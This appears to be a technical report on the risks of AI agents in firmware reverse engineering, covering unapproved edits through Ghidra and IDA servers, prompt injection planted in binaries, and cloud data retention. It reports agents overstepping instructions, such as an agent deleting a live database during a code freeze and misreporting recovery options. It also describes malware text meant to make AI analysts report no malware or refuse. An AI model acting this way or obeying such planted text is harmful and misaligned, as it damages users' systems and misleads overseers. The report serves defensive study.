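An agent can make the right edit in the wrong file when several are open. In mrexodia's server, an agent can name the database it wants to change, and if it doesn't, the edit goes to the active one. Two agents on the same server can accidentally change which database is active for the other, so the server has an option that keeps their sessions apart. Without that option, one agent could be fixing version 1.05 of a thermostat's firmware when another switches to version 1.04. If the first agent doesn't name a database, its next patch would go into the old version. Requiring it to state the bytes it is replacing wouldn't prevent this if the function is identical in both versions. The agent would report that it had fixed the flaw, but version 1.05 would still have it.

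Users often grant broad approvals for convenience. Agent programs such as Claude Code can ask the user before each tool call. The documentation for ReVa, an MCP server for Ghidra, explains how to add a single rule to Claude Code that allows all of ReVa's tools without asking. An engineer might add the rule to avoid confirming hundreds of requests to decompile a function, but it also allows every edit that ReVa offers.

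Text inside a binary can prompt an unapproved change too, if the model treats it as an instruction.

### Documented cases

In the closest real case involving firmware, Microsoft Copilot disabled Jack Darcy's Surface laptop when he had asked only for a backlight adjustment. A request for approval might not have helped. By Darcy's account, the command numbers didn't distinguish reads from writes, so a person who saw only the numbers could not have identified the dangerous commands.

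A software case from July 2025 is clearer, because the agent acted against an explicit instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. It also wrongly told him he could not restore the data. The freeze had existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had the technical permission to delete data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

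### What agents are allowed to run

*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, by Radey, West and Fawaz, examines the source code of published agent systems and reports that they commonly let the model run any command it judges necessary.

CTF-Dojo trains agents on hacking-contest challenges. Its agent has four commands for GDB, a debugger that can pause a running program and change its memory. Three of them set a breakpoint, continue the program or step through it. The fourth passes any command to GDB, which can itself start a command line, so the short list restricts very little. HackSynth, an agent for testing the security of computer systems, runs any Linux command without checking it first. It does this in a container, an isolated environment that helps protect the rest of the computer but not the files inside the container. PentestGPT only suggests commands,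 and a person runs them.

The code review is good evidence of what these programs permit, but the researchers did not measure harm. They counted no unwanted changes and ran no attacks, so they did not test their warning that a malicious binary could take control of an agent. They also name only a few systems without restrictions, all of them research software, so "commonly" is based on a small sample.

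The finding still matters for firmware because removing an MCP server's write functions does little to prevent unapproved changes if the agent can modify an image from the command line.

### Where each tool puts an edit

The tools differ in how far they carry out an edit before someone has to take another step. Any request for approval normally comes from the agent program, such as Claude Code, not from the tools in the table.

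| Tool | Where an edit goes | What the agent can change | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | The database, until someone exports a file | Depends on the server, from names and comments to bytes | Database edits, through the undo list |
| IDA Pro | The database, until someone applies the patches to the file | Names, types, comments and bytes, plus anything a Python script can do | Recent database edits; the file needs a separate step |
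| radare2 | The file itself, if the user opened it for writing | Depends on which commands the server's filter allows | The file, from a backup copy |
| Binary Ninja | Files that the agent saves | Little, because the official server mostly inspects | Not stated for the server |
| REA | Separate output, such as extracted files | No renaming or patching listed | Setup changes, from backups |

An ordinary export can copy a patch from Ghidra's database into a file, which weakens Ghidra's protection. According to Ghidra Docs, the "Original File" export includes modified bytes by default, though the user can choose to export the unmodified bytes instead. In the router example, an engineer who exported the program with the default setting after the clean-up would get a file without the version check.

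The tools available to the agent depend on the server. PyGhidra-MCP lists renames, types, function prototypes and comments as its edits, but it can also delete a binary from the project. The ghidra-mcp server's description on Conare advertises "full write access".

Undo helps only if someone notices the edit. Before pyghidra-mcp could share a window with Ghidra, clearbluejar had to close the server and reopen the project to see what the agent had changed, and by then the session's context was gone. Some servers also save automatically. re-mcp, which works with both IDA and Ghidra, saves the database by default when the agent closes it, so an edit can become part of the project before anyone sees it.

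IDA separates the database from the file more strictly. Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #37* explains that patches stay in the database until the user chooses "Apply patches to input file". IDA also lists the patched locations, and the user can reverse each patch or export the list as a text file. An agent that can run scripts can get around this separation, because Python can write to any file that the user's account can change. mrexodia's server has a tool for running any Python code inside IDA, and Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* describes a "code mode" in which the agent writes and runs its own scripts.

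IDA's undo function has limits that matter when an agent makes many edits. According to Hex-Rays' *Undo an action*, it restores the whole database to its state before the user's last action, which also reverses anything a plugin changed afterwards. If an agent's edits count as plugin changes, a single undo could remove the analyst's last action and every edit the agent has made to the database since. IDA keeps 128 megabytes of undo data by default and discards the oldest first, so a large batch of edits can make earlier ones impossible to undo. Undo also does not affect files outside the database.

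A user of Keypatch, an IDA patching plugin, reported on GitHub that a patch remained in the file on disk after the user undid it in the database. When the user tried to apply the patches again, IDA reported "0/0" because the database matched the original program. IDA has a restore option that writes the original bytes back to the file, according to Hex-Rays' *ApplyPatches*. Using it before undoing the patch is probably safest, while the database still has a record of what changed. Another patching plugin, described on Gitpedia, tries to keep a backup of the original program. According to its documentation, restoring the bytes is easy, but restoring the analysis around them can take manual work.

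radare2, a free command-line tool, offers the least separation. It opens a file read-only unless the user asks for write access, but with write access a patch normally goes straight into the file.

Binary Ninja's official server has few write functions, but the company's AI assistant, Sidekick, can connect to outside MCP servers that may have more. Binary Ninja's *MCP Tools* describes a "Discover Tools" button that lists what a server offers, so a user can check it for write functions before enabling it.

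REA asks for approval during setup, when it shows its proposed changes to the agent's configuration and backs up the old version. Aleinikov contrasts this with the Ghidra servers, which add a plugin and open a local network port. But approving the setup does not approve what the agent does later. For example, REA can run a program to record how it behaves, and that program has the user's permissions, so it can change the user's files.

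### Security flaws in the servers and tools

A flaw in an MCP server can let an outsider make changes without going through the agent or its approval requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-6942 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in radare2-mcp, the server for radare2. In version 1.6.0 and earlier, an attacker could get past the server's command filter and run commands on the computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6942* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the attacker did not need to log in, and lists severity scores of 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10 under two versions of the standard scale.

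A filter that blocks bad commands is a weak safeguard by itself, because one gap can expose everything the user's account can reach. Missing authentication adds to the risk. The server for angr has no authentication by default, and a Ghidra server on GitHub makes its access key optional. Without authentication, another program on the same computer may be able to call the server directly, and its edits would not appear in the agent's conversation.

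Ghidra and IDA have had flaws of their own, which an attacker could use even if no agent was involved:

- AHA!'s *CVE-2026-4946* (2026) describes a flaw in Ghidra that could let a malicious binary run commands on the analyst's computer. Version 12.0.3 fixed it in February.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-52751* (2026) covers a separate flaw in Ghidra before version 12.1, in which a crafted project file could run code.
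- Calif's *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)* reports that a crafted IDA database could lead to the same result. Hex-Rays fixed this in version 9.3sp2.

These advisories describe what an attacker could do, not attacks that happened. They are a reason to keep the tools updated and run them on a separate machine, especially when the firmware or project file comes from a stranger.

### Safeguards and what they cost

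The simplest protection is to keep an untouched original with a recorded hash, which requires little beyond storage. The engineer computes a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, before the session, stores it where the agent can't write, and computes it again afterwards. If the hashes match, the file is intact, whatever commands the agent ran. This would catch a patch written to the wrong firmware version, provided that the engineer had recorded a hash for that version too. It detects changes but doesn't prevent them. It also doesn't help with the analysis database, where every wanted edit changes the hash, so dated copies work better there.

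An agent is less likely to make an unapproved change if its tools are read-only. *IDA Pro MCP Fusion*, a variant of mrexodia's server, turns off editing and arbitrary Python by default. This may do little to limit the agent's own understanding, since the best agents in the comparison with human analysts never renamed a function. It affects people more, because the agent can't leave names and comments in the project for them. Servers also differ in which functions they restrict by default. mrexodia's server hides its debugger tools until the user enables them, but lists byte patching among its ordinary functions. The angr server won't overwrite a saved database unless the request explicitly allows it. This prevents accidents, but the agent can include that permission itself.

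Permission to write files should be separate from permission to edit the database, and the operating system should enforce that separation. If the agent runs under an account that can't change the original image, no Python script or command-line program started from that account can change it either, barring a flaw in the operating system. The agent can test its ideas on a disposable copy. In the camera example, it could patch the copy, confirm its guess about the length check and delete the copy afterwards. This takes extra setup, and someone has to move each wanted patch from the copy to the original.

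A useful approval request identifies the exact file by its hash and shows the location, the old bytes and the new bytes. IDA already displays most of this when a person patches a program. Hex-Rays' *Patch core* lists the original value, the current value and the position in the file. For the temperature check discussed earlier, the request would show D7 changing to 97, which most readers couldn't interpret. It should therefore also show the instruction changing from `cset w0, gt` to `cset w0, hi`, with a note that the comparison is now unsigned. The approver still needs to know enough to see why that matters, and an expert's time is probably the largest expense.

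A change log lets someone find and reverse edits later. Ghidra's labeled undo entries and IDA's list of patches each provide part of such a log. The server should write the log, not the model, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as when Claude took credit for Bishop Fox's suggestion in the SonicWall experiment. A script or command-line program can bypass the server's log, so someone still needs to compare the firmware byte by byte with the untouched original. The log also takes time to read, and it may contain proprietary code that needs protection.

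Keeping signing keys out of the agent's reach can confine an unapproved change to the engineer's computer. However, it slows each release and does not protect devices that accept unsigned firmware.

### Approval fatigue

Approval works only if people read the requests. If an agent asks before each of 1,000 renames and a person spends ten seconds on each, the review takes nearly three hours. Most requests will be harmless, so the person is likely to start accepting them without reading them, or to add a rule like the one for ReVa. A dangerous request could then get through because it looks like the others.

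Fewer approval requests would help, provided that the remaining ones cover edits that are hard to reverse. An agent could read code without approval and batch its new names for later review, listing functions with many callers first. Each write to a firmware file would need its own approval. An engineer might then see three requests a day instead of hundreds and have time to check the instructions in each.

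Under this arrangement, some wrong names will get into the database, where they can mislead later work. The arrangement also depends on sorting actions correctly by their consequences. In the Surface case, commands that seemed to be part of a search for a setting overwrote firmware. If nobody knows whether a command reads or writes, the agent should have to ask before using it, even if that means more interruptions.

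## Can text inside a binary steer the agent?

In experiments, text inside a binary can make an agent misdescribe a program or propose an unsafe action. The model processes this text in the same context as the user's request, and may follow it as an instruction, treat it as true or later repeat it as fact. Malware authors have been trying to exploit this since at least 2025, though the published cases show almost no evidence of success. The most reliable protection in tests so far is software outside the model that controls which actions the agent can take.

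### How a program's text reaches the model

A program's author chooses much of what an agent reads. Even a stripped binary keeps the text the program uses, such as error messages and file names, and may keep metadata such as a version number. Unstripped binaries also contain the names the author gave to functions and variables.

Suppose a camera's update program contains the message "Update failed". The compiler stores that text in the program's read-only data, and Ghidra shows it in the decompiled function that uses it. The bridge passes the function to the agent, which adds it to the model's context alongside the user's request. A sentence addressed to an AI analyst would reach the model the same way.

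Ghidra would have reported the sentence accurately, because it really is in the program. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) separates the question of whether a tool's output is accurate from whether the agent should follow the text inside it. For example, a monitoring tool's record of a network message is good evidence that the program sent it. But the program's author chose the wording, so the agent should not let it determine what to do next.

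Firmware has more places for text that could steer an agent than a single compiled program does. In a Linux-based image, for example, the scripts, web pages and settings files can still contain comments. The text could come from the manufacturer, a component supplier or someone who altered the image later.

### Attempts found in malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented attempt. In June 2025, someone uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The program contained a short passage telling any AI model to drop its instructions and report no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model complied. The malware looked unfinished, since it printed the collected files to the screen instead of sending them to anyone.

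A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later in Mac malware that SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and a full disk. They imitate the format an analysis system might use, apparently to make the agent stop early or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing them on a model. VirusTotal's static scanners had not flagged the file when the report came out, but such scanners mostly look for known patterns, so this isn't evidence that the messages worked.

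The third case, Hades, is a campaign that spread password-stealing code through Python packages. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the planted text is in a comment at the top of a JavaScript file, so it doesn't show that such text can survive compilation. The comment combines fake system instructions with requests on forbidden subjects, which Schneier (2026) identifies as nuclear and biological weapons in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. It is apparently meant to make the model refuse to analyze the file before it reaches the malicious code. Socket calls this "not a magical bypass", because ordinary methods such as pattern matching still work.

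The only sign that the Hades text worked is an anecdote. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one person gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and the chat paused. The article calls this "by no means scientific". The pause also wasn't a verdict that the file is safe.

The security company ESET found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. ESET also describes a JavaScript package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious code. ESET gives no test results for either attempt.

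A comment like the one in Hades could survive in a firmware image's scripts. Even without planted text, GPT-6 Astra often refused to analyse the programs in SRE-Bench when its safeguards were on. An automated system should therefore record a refusal or an interrupted run as "not analysed" rather than "nothing found", which would give an attacker the result they wanted.

### Experiments in which the text worked

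In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) of the US Naval Postgraduate School demonstrated the attack on an agent connected to Ghidra. They used the GhidraMCP bridge, an agent program called Cline and a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. They wrote four short programs and planted text in each that was meant to make the agent describe a different program, without changing what the program did.

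The agent gave the false description in all four cases. One program printed "Hello, World!", but the agent reported that it printed Fibonacci numbers. Another checked whether a file existed, and the agent reported that it added two numbers.

The same programs misled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the researchers had not used to develop the text. The model found the "Hello, World!" message with another tool but disregarded this correct evidence in its conclusion.

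In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) repeated the attack with 20 programs and tested two filters that inspect a tool's output before the model reads it. Without the filters, all 20 programs misled Qwen3-8B and 13 misled GPT-OSS-120B. Attackers can evade content filters, so text that passes one isn't necessarily safe.

GPT-OSS-120B was among the weakest models in the comparison with human analysts, so these results may not apply to stronger models. Crawford and colleagues leave tests on leading commercial models to future work. They also note that a person would easily spot the long passage of text.

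*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models with text that contained no instructions but presented malware as a legitimate security product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs, but after the researchers added the false story, it called 30 of those 35 harmless. Direct orders to the same model changed none of the 35 verdicts. The false story affected GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 less, mostly lowering their confidence or the severity they assigned.

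A model that ignores orders in a program may therefore still be misled by false claims in it. Asking Gemini to verify what it read roughly halved its wrong verdicts, but the model still classified 42.9% of the malware as harmless. The story also changed 16 of 40 verdicts on Linux programs, which use the same file format as the programs in many routers.

These models received a summary of each file, with its text, metadata and imported functions, and gave one answer. An agent with a decompiler could check claims in the text against the code, which might make the agent harder to fool, but someone would have to make sure that it did this check.

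### Three ways to misuse correct output

Santos-Grueiro's study covers both text that gives orders and text that makes false claims. It defines three failures in which a tool reports something correctly but the agent gives it too much weight. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Failure | Name in the study | Example in router firmware |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes text as an instruction | Authority confusion | A message in a program tells the agent to skip the network code, and it does |
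| The agent counts repeated views as separate evidence | Evidence confusion | Three tools show the same text, and the agent treats this as three findings |
| The agent treats a stored guess as fact | Tainted-state promotion | A note about a possible backdoor becomes a confirmed backdoor in a later report |

An agent can quote suspicious text, or use it as a reason to investigate further, without committing any of these failures.

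Santos-Grueiro built RARE-Bench to test whether text or metadata in a binary can steer an agent. Each test program has a clean version and an adversarial version, which behave the same on a fixed set of inputs but contain different text or metadata. Control versions add harmless content to check whether extra material alone causes mistakes. A set of safeguards called RARE-Guard checks the model's proposed actions, its claims and the notes it stores.

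The first and largest study made 11,520 calls to four models, using 30 base programs. With no safeguards, failures were only 3.9 percentage points more common on adversarial programs than on clean ones (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 9.6). The interval includes zero, so the planted content may have had no overall effect. Santos-Grueiro calls these results exploratory because many responses could not be scored and the scoring targets were written after the responses were collected.

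### Blocking an action that the text suggests

The next study, called the holdout, used 20 new programs and fixed its targets and rules in advance. It tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on every program, for 40 cases per condition. When the prompt mixed the program's text with everything else, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of the 40 adversarial cases and none of the 40 clean ones.

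Santos-Grueiro then marked everything from the program as data and kept it separate from the analyst's instructions. This reduced unsafe proposals from 35 to 15, but it still failed in more than a third of the cases.

The remaining protection, called Tool Authorization, was a check outside the model. The model could only submit requests, each naming a tool, its settings and a purpose. Ordinary software then checked each request against a list of permitted tools, the analyst's permissions and resource limits. It denied all 15 unsafe requests and allowed all 40 requests made when the analyst had asked for the matching action.

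The software achieved its perfect score by denying anything the analyst hadn't permitted. It didn't have to recognise an attack, and text in a program cannot change those permissions. Permissions will be harder to write for a real investigation, where the analyst may not know in advance which tools the agent will need. Even with permission, the model completed the task in only eight of the 40 cases with a legitimate request.

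A third study used 16 more programs and the actual output of Ghidra, angr and r2pipe, which lets other software control radare2. The planted text reached the model in all 32 adversarial sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so Tool Authorization had no unsafe action to deny.

The three studies used different programs and tasks, so their results can't be averaged. The 35 of 40 result shows that a particular attack can work very well on these models, but it isn't an estimate of how often planted text works in general. The 0 of 32 result doesn't prove that a normal set of tools is safe.

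### One string seen by three tools

Analysts often check a finding with a second tool. This can catch the first tool's errors, but it doesn't help when both tools correctly display the same misleading text.

Suppose a router program contains the text `remote_shell_enabled` but has no remote shell, a feature that lets someone run commands on the router from another computer. Ghidra, r2pipe and angr each report the text and the code that refers to it. The agent claims that the router has a remote shell and cites all three reports. Because the reports all come from one location in the binary, they count as only one piece of evidence.

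RARE-Guard gives every report an identifier and keeps a separate record of its provenance, meaning the location or program run it came from. The model can cite an identifier but can't see or change the provenance record. The Support Gate first checks whether each cited report is the right kind of evidence for the claim and whether there are enough reports. The Provenance Gate then groups reports with the same origin, counts each group once and applies the same rule again.

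In the router example, the three reports count as one, which is too few to confirm the claim. If someone ran the firmware and saw it open a remote shell, that observation would count separately.

Santos-Grueiro applied both checks to the same draft reports, so the difference comes from how they count evidence and not from new answers by the model:

| Claims accepted | False, counted separately | False, grouped by origin | True, with either method |
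|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 20 programs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Tool output, 16 programs | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Santos-Grueiro also tested the second check with false provenance records that gave every report a different origin. It then made the same decision as the first check in all 384 comparisons, so the improvement depended entirely on having correct records.

In 16 of the 32 false claims based on tool output, the three reports came from exactly the same location. In the other 16, they came from different locations but shared an earlier source. For example, an unpacking tool might produce two pieces of text from one compressed block. Grouping by exact location did not stop any of those other 16 claims. The Provenance Gate rejected them only when it also followed the record of how each item had been produced.

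With output from only one tool, the false claims never had enough support to pass even the first check. But some true claims also lost support when that tool was r2pipe or angr. Drafts based on Ghidra alone supported the true claim in all 16 cases, while those based on r2pipe alone did so in nine and those based on angr alone in five. Combining tools is therefore still useful, as long as the system tracks where each observation came from.

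ESET recommends checking an AI's conclusions with other models and human experts. A second model may catch the first one's mistake, but agreement between them is weak evidence if both have read the same planted text. Running the program or having a person trace the code would be a better check.

Grouping prevented one kind of error, but it doesn't catch every false claim. With the clean programs, both methods accepted a false claim in six of 32 drafts. In the holdout, the share of responses that were both correct and safe rose only from 40.6% to 47.8% with grouping.

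The final report also needs protection. At first, a free-text answer repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, even though the Provenance Gate had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having ordinary software build the report from the checked claims. If the model can write a summary afterwards, it can put a rejected claim back in.

Most agents that work with Ghidra or IDA would need changes to use this method. The bridge would have to attach an identifier and an origin to every result, and the agent would have to keep them as it combined results. Once a system has merged everything into plain text, it cannot reliably recover which observations share a source. Even a complete record shows only known connections, so two groups of observations with different recorded origins may still depend on each other.

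### Guesses that later become facts

Planted text can affect an agent's work after the agent has stopped reading it. For example, an agent may read a misleading message and save the note "possible remote shell", and a later session could then report the remote shell as confirmed. A wrong function name can cause the same problem if a later session treats the guess behind it as fact.

RARE-Guard stores each claim with its status, its evidence and a mark showing that it came from untrusted material. An agent can change a guess to a confirmed finding only after another evidence check. Santos-Grueiro tested this on eight programs with two models, 16 cases in total. In eight cases, the model tried to save an unsupported claim as confirmed. The evidence checks downgraded all eight, so RARE-Guard stored all 16 as guesses.

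When the models retrieved these notes without new evidence, they never tried to upgrade them, even when the system had reduced the notes to plain text. The storage safeguard preserved the labels correctly, but the test can't show whether it would have stopped an unsupported upgrade.

When given new supporting evidence, the models confirmed 11 of 16 claims when the labels were intact and 8 of 16 when the notes were plain text. This difference could easily be due to chance. The test covered only one round of saving and retrieving notes, while a large firmware project may pass notes through dozens of sessions.

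### Byte patches and data leaks

No published study appears to have measured how often text in a binary makes an agent patch a byte or send data to an attacker. The Naval Postgraduate School studies measured false descriptions, and Choi and colleagues measured wrong verdicts. Santos-Grueiro measured proposed actions and false claims, but the test used harmless programs written for it and compiled for 64-bit PC processors. The agent in that study had a few tools and no command line, and it never edited firmware on its own.

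The closest demonstration of real harm involved source code. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted code for security problems. Planted instructions led the agents to run malicious code on the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the agents were in a mode that lets them run low-risk commands without asking anyone, and that they misjudged the action as safe.

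This proof of concept shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Malicious code with the user's permissions could alter or upload a firmware image, so the missing measurements don't rule out planted text causing a patch or a leak.

The AI Now Institute concludes that changes to the model can't fix this weakness. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. This would rule out any firmware setup in which the agent has a command line. The institute also doubts that human approval is enough, partly because of approval fatigue.

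The holdout results suggest a narrower solution, in which the model no longer decides whether a command is safe. In the mode that Infosecurity Magazine describes, the agent that had read the planted material also made that decision. Tool Authorization instead used fixed rules that the text could not influence. A similar check for firmware could deny all network connections and allow writes only to a disposable copy of the image.

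Even then, a broad permission to edit that copy could let the agent make changes the engineer didn't ask for. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a length check in a router's web server, and text elsewhere in the image contains instructions to disable the signature check. If the engineer has permitted any byte patch, the authorisation software would allow both edits. If the permission covers only the bytes of the length check, the software would deny the second edit. It still could not check whether the agent had written the correct bytes for the first, so the engineer would have to test that patch as carefully as any other.

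## What happens to proprietary code sent to a cloud model?

An agent that uses a cloud model discloses code to the provider even without an attack, because the model must receive a function to analyse it. How the code is then stored and used depends on the provider, the type of account and sometimes the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't train on business customers' data by default, but they often keep it for 30 days or more. Running an open-weight model on the analyst's own machine avoids this disclosure, but it means accepting weaker results or using more powerful hardware.

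### What leaves the analyst's machine

Ghidra and IDA Pro run on the analyst's computer, so the firmware image can stay there, but the agent includes every function it decompiles in its next request to the model. Claude Code, for example, runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data policies*. Encryption protects this data in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

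Requests to the model can contain decompiled functions, raw bytes, error messages and the addresses of update servers. File names may reveal a supplier or an unreleased product. The requests also include names and comments from the analysis database, the analyst's questions, and the agent's conclusions, which may describe an unpatched flaw.

Firmware can also contain passwords and private keys, and an agent searching for flaws will look for these in particular. In Bishop Fox's SonicWall experiment, any key that appeared in a tool result went to the model's servers.

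With a cloud model, the D-Link session would have sent the provider the names of six binaries, several decompiled functions and a written description of the flaw. clearbluejar ran the model locally, so none of this left the laptop. A leak would have revealed little about the code, because D-Link's public archive still offers the same firmware.

### How much of an image an agent sends

Suppose a router image unpacks to 20 million bytes. Its web server has 1,500 functions averaging 200 bytes of machine code each, or 300,000 bytes in total. Each function decompiles to about 1,000 characters. The server also contains 3,000 strings of 30 characters each, and a list of its function names takes 30,000 characters. The table estimates what an agent would send for three tasks, assuming that the last two begin with the lists of strings and function names.

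| Task | Functions read | Characters sent | Share of the server's code | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one function and three helpers | 4 | 4,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Look for a flaw in the web server | 150 | 270,000 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Name every function | 1,500 | 1,620,000 | 100% | 2% |

The last column counts machine code and strings. Real programs could differ several-fold from these assumptions, but the counts would still depend heavily on the task.

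In the second task, the agent reads only a tenth of the code but receives every string, so a password could leave the machine even if the agent never opens the function that uses it. The analyst also can't easily predict which functions the agent will read, because the strongest agents jump around a program, a pattern called greedy fetching.

Network traffic can overstate how much code has reached the provider, because many agent programs resend the whole conversation with each request. If the second task takes 150 requests and the conversation grows steadily to 270,000 characters, the average request contains 135,000 characters and the total is about 20 million. That is as large as the unpacked image, but the provider has received only 0.6% of the image's contents.

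### Where the code can end up

Some of the ways third parties could obtain the code are ordinary practice, some are possible under a contract, and some have no known example involving firmware.

| Exposure | Status |
|---|---|
| The provider stores the code | Documented in the providers' terms |
| The provider's staff read it | Documented for some consumer and free services; contractually possible for flagged business data |
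| A court or government obtains it | Contractually possible |
| The provider trains on it | Documented for some consumer and free services; excluded by default for business use |
| A plug-in vendor or model router stores it | Contractually possible |
| Someone steals it from the provider | Hypothetical for firmware |
| The agent sends it to someone else | Demonstrated as a risk, but with no known firmware case |

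Legal demands can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order applied even to conversations unrelated to the newspaper. OpenAI therefore kept customers' data for longer than its usual terms provided, although the order didn't give the newspaper free access to it.

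A local Ghidra bridge doesn't have to involve another company, but a remote MCP server does. OpenAI warns that data sent to a remote server falls under that server's retention policy. A model router, which forwards requests to one of several providers, also handles the text, so its terms matter as well as the provider's.

A thief could target the customer's account instead of the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases of people stealing or misusing enterprise customers' credentials. It doesn't describe any loss of firmware, but stolen credentials could expose saved sessions or uploaded files.

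An agent can also disclose code through an ordinary web search. If it searches for an unusual error message from an unreleased product, the search service receives that message. When the Gemini API uses Google Search, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 30 days, and customers can't turn this storage off. Text planted in a binary could cause a more serious leak, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

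### Training and retention terms

Providers usually offer stronger protection to businesses than to people with personal accounts. The table compares the terms as of autumn 2026. An API is the connection that software, including an agent program, uses to send requests to a model.

| Service | Used for training? | Usual retention | Zero retention available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | If the user allows it | 5 years if allowed, otherwise 30 days | No |
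| Claude API | Only with permission | Up to 30 days | On request, with limits for some models |
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Unless the user opts out | Until deleted, then normally up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days, sometimes longer for stored data | With approval |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | If activity saving is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with saving off | No |
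| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, except in much of Europe | 55 days for abuse monitoring | No |
| Gemini API, paid | No | 55 days for abuse monitoring | With approval |

A person who signs in to Claude Code with a Pro or Max account gets the personal terms rather than the business terms, even when working on an employer's firmware.

Google applies different data rules to its paid and unpaid services. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, lets human reviewers read material from the unpaid service, and Google tells users not to submit confidential information to it. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid service's data rules also apply to free use. Google's *Additional usage policies* sets a 55-day retention period, during which Google uses the data only to enforce its policies.

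The Gemini app has different rules. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. If the user turns off activity saving, Google won't use future chats for training unless the user submits feedback, but reviewers may still read some of those chats for safety reasons.

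OpenAI's API terms have excluded customers' data from training by default since 1 March 2023. But one of its main interfaces for agents, the Responses API, normally stores responses for at least 30 days so that a program can retrieve them later. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

Anthropic states in *API and data retention* that it doesn't keep API conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it promises to delete content within 30 days. Both can be true if Anthropic usually deletes the content sooner, but a customer with confidential firmware should plan for 30 days unless its contract sets a shorter period.

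### Exceptions to zero retention

Under zero retention, the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after it has answered. But the arrangement can exclude particular features, models or requests.

The exception most relevant to firmware covers content that safety systems flag. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero retention. For ordinary commercial accounts, it can also keep the safety system's scores for seven years. Firmware analysts may trigger this exception more often than most customers, because finding a flaw in a router can look like preparing an attack on it. OpenAI's safeguards, for example, often made Astra refuse to work on the SRE-Bench programs. The providers don't publish how often they flag this kind of work.

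Some features also require storage, and zero-retention agreements don't cover them. These include Anthropic's MCP connector, which reaches remote tools through Anthropic's own service, and its tool for running code on Anthropic's machines, which can keep data for up to 30 days. The API doesn't block these features for customers with a zero-retention agreement, so an engineer can send data that the agreement doesn't cover by turning one on.

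How long a provider keeps code also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models that require 30 days' retention, including Fable 5.2, added on 9 November 2026. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models on SRE-Bench, isn't on the list, so companies can still use it under ordinary zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company keeps the text because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its staff can't read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when a safety system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access.

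The requirement was unpopular. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Despite the title, only eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, and only for a limited time while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated software still analyses the data there, but Anthropic's staff don't have to review it.

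OpenAI announced a similar system on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. When its software detects misuse across several requests, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert but not the customer's text. To investigate severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read flagged content.

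Buying a model through another cloud company changes who holds the data, and the documents sometimes conflict on who that is. Anthropic says retained Fable data stays inside Google's environment when a customer uses Google Cloud. But Google says customers who want Fable 5 must let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. A company whose confidentiality agreement permits only Google to receive its code should get written confirmation of who will receive the code before sending it.

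### Trade secrets, contracts and export rules

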